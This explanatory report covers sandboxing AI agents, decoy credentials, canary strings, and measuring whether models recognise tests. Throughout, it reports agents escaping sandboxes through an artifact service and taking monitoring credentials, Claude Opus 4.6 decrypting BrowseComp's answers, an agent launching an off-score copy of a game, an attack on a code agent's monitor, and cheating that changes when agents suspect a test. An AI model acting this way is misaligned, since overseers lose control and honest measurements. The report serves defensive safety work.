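A forum contributor, deepy, suggests running agents behind both gVisor and a hypervisor, with no service that relays requests to the internet. Escaping from both layers should be much harder than finding a bug in a relay. Agents might still coordinate through other shared services, but deepy thinks careful design can prevent or limit this because those services are supposed to be read-only. Artifactory was not read-only even before anyone exploited a flaw, since the agents could leave notes in it.

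However, the agents also discovered several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so fixing the known ones would not have stopped them. The relapse on July 8 shows the limits of repairing one flaw at a time. Removing the service is more reliable because it also removes the flaws nobody has found.

#### A contest that defenders may lose

The security firm Trail of Bits is less optimistic about virtual machines. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. The firm tested GPT-5.6-Cyber, which succeeded often enough to convince the tester. The firm blames "too much attack surface", meaning that too many parts, even a simulated display, give an attacker a place where they might find a flaw.

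That result applies less directly to a microVM, which usually leaves out displays and many other features. Even so, using a virtual machine does not by itself guarantee safety. The operator also has to know which features are on and which services the machine can reach.

Schneier goes further in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calling attempts at control futile and urging policymakers to concentrate on defence. If other developers will soon have models with the same skills, even perfect sandboxes at OpenAI won't protect everyone else. But this is mainly an argument about public policy, and a company testing its own agent still needs to keep answers and signing keys away from it, whatever other developers do.

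#### What the dispute turns on

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They choose which programs and services the agent can reach, they can use their own models to search for flaws first, and they can stop the agent. In July, OpenAI could still end the attack by shutting down the runs. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that agents have already broken into systems and out of sandboxes, but that a full escape remains hypothetical.

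A developer testing its newest model is in a weaker position. Even if earlier models tested the sandbox thoroughly, the new one is more capable and may find flaws that they missed. Continual testing with the strongest available model reduces this risk but can't eliminate it before the new model's first run. A new model should therefore start with access to fewer services and under closer supervision than its predecessors, and gain more access only as evidence builds up.

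Usefulness also limits how strict a sandbox can be. Willison once asked Claude Fable 5 to test some virtual-machine software in a sandbox that couldn't run it. The agent ran the tests on GitHub's automated build service instead. This was creative and harmless, but it shows that an agent's environment effectively includes every service that will run code for it. An operator can remove such services from a dangerous test much more easily than from everyday programming work.

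Relying on a monitor instead is also risky. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's monitor. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, the monitor blocked Claude from shutting down the malicious program. Both men recommend a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials.

Better containment might also remove a reason for caution. deepy worries that OpenAI's proposed pause would end once its security improved, even without a stronger case that its models are aligned. A developer with a good sandbox might then continue training agents that keep trying to escape it.

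An operator who doubts the sandbox can still keep the grader's answers, the monitor's credentials and the log's signing key on systems with no connection to any service the agents use. OpenAI's monitoring credentials weren't separated this way. Agents that had compromised Artifactory could then obtain credentials for the store that held the monitoring credentials.

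## Can tests and decoys be kept from being recognised?

An operator can protect a signing key by moving it to a machine the agent can't reach, but can't hide a test or a decoy that way. Even if the operator removes every label, the agent still sees the task or the file and may work out that it is a test or a decoy.

An agent can infer from a few clues that it is being tested, though it could not infer a random signing key this way. Suppose one in 1,000 of its sessions is a test, so the odds of a test are 1 to 999 when a session starts. Each feature the agent notices that is ten times as common in tests as in real work multiplies those odds by ten. Three such features make a test about as likely as not, and a fourth raises the probability to about 91%. This assumes the features are independent, but real ones overlap, so an agent would need somewhat more of them.

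### A benchmark that an agent identified

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that Anthropic ran a team of agents on it in early 2026. On two questions, Claude Opus 4.6 began to suspect from the question itself that it was taking a test, then worked out which test it was and obtained the answers. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier case of a model doing this without knowing in advance which benchmark it faced.

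BrowseComp encrypts its answers but includes the key in its public source code. This keeps plain-text answers out of search results and makes a model less likely to learn them by accident in training, but an agent that can read the code and run programs can still decrypt them. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the encryption method can be public, but the key must be secret.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists the corrections Anthropic made to the model's scores in March. When several agents worked together, 11 of the 1,266 answers (0.87%) came from benchmark material, compared with three (0.24%) for a single agent. The 11 include the two above, and the other nine involved answers that had leaked onto the web. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 questions, and the agents answered eight correctly without benchmark material. The multi-agent score fell only from 86.81%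 to 86.57%.

The effect on the score was small partly because most attempts failed. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 tried the same approach on 16 other questions but ran into obstacles such as unreadable file formats and pages that required authentication. In all, it tried to identify the test on 18 questions, or 1.4% of the total. In four cases, the model searched for the test instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer.

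Anthropic doesn't class this as a safety failure, because it had placed no limits on how the model could search. The case shows that a model can identify a test, but not that it would break a rule to get the answers.

### Hiding the name of a puzzle game

Rodionov's puzzle games come from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. After the audits described earlier, Rodionov removed the names of the benchmark and the game from the files, process details and services that had exposed them. The agent's web search is also off, and its only outside connection is a proxy to OpenAI's services, so an agent that recovered a name would have nowhere to look it up.

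The audits also found an old run in which an agent appears to have started a second copy of its game, where it could try moves that didn't count towards its score. The server now refuses to start a second copy. Rodionov noticed that simpler agents with fewer constraints on their behaviour were more likely to use such openings, so a harness that looks safe with one agent may leak with another. A known gap in the current version is that an agent might edit its own settings to turn web search back on, though Rodionov has not seen one do so.

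In the follow-up study from July 2026, Rodionov ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the improved harness. In the best set-up, it completed every level of all 25 public games with fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. Because the model came out after the games did, it may still have recognised some of them despite the earlier work, and Rodionov draws conclusions only about the public games.

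ARC-AGI-3 keeps other games private for this reason. An agent can't remember an unpublished game, whatever it infers about the benchmark. Private games need the same protection as any other hidden data, and each use exposes them to whoever runs the model.

### Decoys that have to blend in

Computer security has used decoys for decades, and their designers have thought carefully about where to keep the list of which items are fake. In Juels and Rivest's honeywords scheme from 2013, each account might have 20 stored passwords, one real and 19 invented. A second server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real one. When somebody logs in, the main server finds which of the 20 passwords matches and sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong.

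A thief who steals the password file and decodes all 20 passwords still has to choose one. If the decoys are perfect, the thief has a 5% chance of choosing correctly and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. If 15 of the decoys look invented, the thief can ignore them, and the chance of choosing correctly rises to 20%, however well the operator protects the honeychecker.

In their 2009 work on decoy documents, Brian Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University avoided the need for a list of decoys by putting a marker, computed with a secret key, in each one. Software that held the key could recognise a decoy when somebody opened it, but to anyone else the marker looked like random data. They ran that software on the same computer as the documents. An operator using this method against an agent with shell access would want to keep the key and the checking on a separate computer.

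The alarm on a decoy credential naturally sits outside the sandbox, where the agent can't switch it off. The operator creates a fake access key and registers it with the service or credential proxy that handles the real ones. The service or proxy then refuses any request that uses the fake key and alerts the operator. If the refusal looks like any other, the agent doesn't learn that it used a decoy.

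Decoy files produce more false alarms than decoy credentials, because coding agents often search whole folders for a word, and such a search opens every file in them. Using a decoy credential is better evidence, because the agent has to take the credential and try it somewhere.

A decoy has to resemble the real items around it in every way the agent can see. The simplest approach is to create both with the same tools and treat them the same way afterwards. Rouxii succeeded at spotting honeypots once it had good hints, which shows that decoys can be recognised when they share features that anyone can study. Operators can test their decoys by telling a trial agent that some exist and asking it to pick them out. If the agent does better than chance, the decoys need to be improved.

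OpenAI added decoy tripwires to its research systems after the July break-in. An advantage of putting a decoy in a working system is that everything else in the session is real, so only the decoy has to convince the agent. In a test, the evaluator has to make the whole environment convincing.

### Canary strings: labelling a test on purpose

Some evaluators put an open label on their tests. A canary string is a long random string that a benchmark's designers include in every file, along with a request not to train on it. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that Google and hundreds of outside contributors published in 2022, made the practice well known. (Security companies use the similar term "canary token" for a decoy that raises an alarm, which is a hidden trap and not a label.)

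The string also helps check whether a model was trained on the test. Because the string is random, a model that can complete it from the first few characters was almost certainly trained on it. A model that can't complete it may still have been trained on the test questions, since people often copy them into articles or forum posts without the string. Filtering also works only if developers do it correctly. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data.

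An agent with a shell can read the same label that developers use to filter a test out of training data. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the label in the published files but removing it from the copy in the agent's workspace. The label then has to be added to the records of the run before anyone publishes them, or the next model may learn the test from them. An agent with web access could still find the labelled copy, so the evaluator might also have the proxy block any page that contains the label.

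In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter descriptions of particular training environments, tests and oversight mechanisms, as well as test questions, out of the training data of potentially dangerous models. A model that had never read about a monitoring scheme would have less information for guessing whether it was in one. Cam thinks the filtering is technically feasible but says the case for it rests heavily on intuition, and colleagues at the research group Geodesic are now running experiments. Filtering would not remove clues in the task itself or material an agent can look up while it works.

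### How often models recognise a test

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. The forum contributor cheema (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, using tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice it made.

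| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures leave out transcripts in which the model suspected a test but the suspicion had no visible effect, so the total share with some suspicion is probably higher. They also come from artificial audits, and more realistic tests might produce lower rates. cheema finds the card's wording confusing and considers the true prevalence unclear.

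Older work mostly measured awareness by what models wrote. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, puts it at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. That measure isn't comparable with Anthropic's later one, but the direction is the same.

Counting a model's written remarks about being tested misses some of its awareness. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always voice its awareness of tests. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that one measurement showed a rise in that model's voiced awareness and another didn't, and that Anthropic trusted the first. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company still underestimated evaluation awareness. It also warns that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement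 may reflect shared assumptions.

A rise in voiced awareness of being tested is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found significantly more of it in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Sonnet 5 may notice more tests, or it may more often mention the ones it notices, which would be good for overseers.

### Whether recognition changes what agents do

Some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects an analyst, which is a worrying precedent for testing AI agents. Aonzo and colleagues recount how analysts made their environments more realistic and malware authors found subtler checks, with neither side winning after decades. The comparison implies that an agent's good conduct in a test is weak evidence about its conduct elsewhere.

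The obvious objection is that people write malware to deceive analysts, whereas nobody builds an agent for that purpose. An agent might notice a test and carry on as before. Aonzo and colleagues accept that the evidence about agents is preliminary. Part of it comes from "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave only when they saw a trigger. That work shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces it.

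Three more recent sets of experiments changed what a model believed about its situation and measured the effect. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) gave agents at OpenAI different information about a safety test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum contributor peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. Anthropic weakened the internal signals that Opus 4.6 uses to represent being in a test, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

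| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Arnesen | Told agents that they were in an evaluation | No significant change |
| Hsu and Arnesen | Also named the evaluation's aim, correctly or incorrectly | Large changes, in opposite directions |
| peralice | Told Claude Fable 5.1 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour | Cheating went from 57% to 53% |
| peralice | Told Claude Fable 5.2 the same | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
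| Anthropic | Weakened Opus 4.6's sense of being in a test | Modest rise in some misbehaviour, little effect on other tests |

Fable 5.2 fits the malware comparison best, since it cheated about a fifth as often once it knew about the test. But in the added line, peralice also revealed the test's purpose by mentioning that the benchmark measures behaviour. That makes the result easier to reconcile with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that knowing a test's purpose matters more than knowing that it is a test. This distinction may also explain why agents in CheatBench that voiced suspicion cheated no less than the others, since an agent can suspect a test without knowing which behaviour will count against it.

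peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also includes a warning about low scores. On peralice's unfinished benchmark of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 cheated as well, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. Gray Swan's tracker gives both models the same rate. Some of Fable 5.2's apparent lead may therefore come from recognising traps.

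Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be less careful when it thinks the consequences are real. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it spots a harmful request. In that case, it would also do this with real users, and the weakened model would be the unrepresentative one. Mowshowitz thinks an experiment could distinguish between these explanations fairly easily. The treatment also reduced the model's written mentions of tests more than its unspoken awareness of them, so removing that awareness completely might have had a larger effect. Hobbhahn reports a similar pattern in other models, which showed less covert harmful behaviour when researchers added awareness of being tested and more when they removed it.

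Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with real use, and the malware comparison fails there. They studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was for.

An agent that thinks a restriction is part of a puzzle may try to get round it, whereas in real work it would stop and ask. In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude similarly broke into real systems that it thought were part of an exercise. Recognising a test can therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card is that it gives neither the direction nor the size of this effect. An evaluator who knows only the 43% figure can't correct for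 the effect.

### Building tests from real use

An evaluator can build a test from real work and change as little as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI take conversations from a recent product, remove identifying details, and have the new model continue them. Apart from those details, the user's side of the conversation is real, so it contains few signs of a test.

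Outside evaluators don't have a company's private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each wrote a new final reply. A judge model checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with their best estimates from real use. They point out that people use AI differently now, so old public conversations may not bring out the failures that matter today.

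Testing with recorded sessions is harder for agents than for chatbots. A recorded session contains only the results of the commands that the original agent ran. If the new agent runs a different command, the evaluator has to simulate a believable result, and mistakes can reveal the test. Recorded sessions may also contain working credentials, which the evaluator has to replace without leaving obvious gaps.

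Aonzo and colleagues suggest "shadow executions", in which the agent works with copies of the real services and a control holds back any irreversible action. The evaluator compares the agent's behaviour with how it behaves on the same task in an ordinary test. They also recommend running each task in several versions of the harness, reporting the worst result, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after release. A difference between versions is useful even if nobody can tell what the agent noticed.

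Some evaluators believe they have already made tests that models can't recognise. Anthropic used sandboxes that it thought Opus 4.8 couldn't tell from real use, and the model behaved well in them. Ivanov says models couldn't distinguish LURE, a set of tests for scheming, from production data. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* explains why such claims are hard to confirm. Asking a model whether it recognises a test, or reading its internal activity, gives only a proxy for what would change its behaviour. Checking the proxy requires data from real use, which is what the test was meant to predict. The proxy would also be less reliable if the model hid its awareness.

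OpenAI no longer relies on tests alone. It also monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Hsu and Arnesen's team has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Such tracking works for behaviour that is common enough to measure and mild enough to tolerate, but a developer can't wait to see how often a released agent steals a signing key.

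### Making real use look like a test

*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes the reverse approach, making real settings resemble tests. A model that meant to misbehave only in real use would need to be confident that it was in real use, and the resemblance is meant to undermine that confidence. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent can't use a feature that is equally common in both settings to tell them apart.

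Operators could, with little effort, make tests harder for agents to recognise by using the same kind of sandbox, the same logging service and the same monitor for tests and real work. They would have good reasons to do this anyway, and it involves no deception. A similar change happened unplanned with malware. Once companies ran their ordinary work on virtual machines, finding a virtual machine was no longer a sure sign of an analyst.

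Planting false signs of a test in real work is riskier. It might restrain an agent that is waiting for a safe moment to misbehave, but Anthropic's incidents suggest that an agent that doubts whether anything is real may take less care with its users' systems. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and act as if the consequences may be real. If an agent reliably did this, the evaluation flag would not need to be secret, though confirming that it did would again require comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use.
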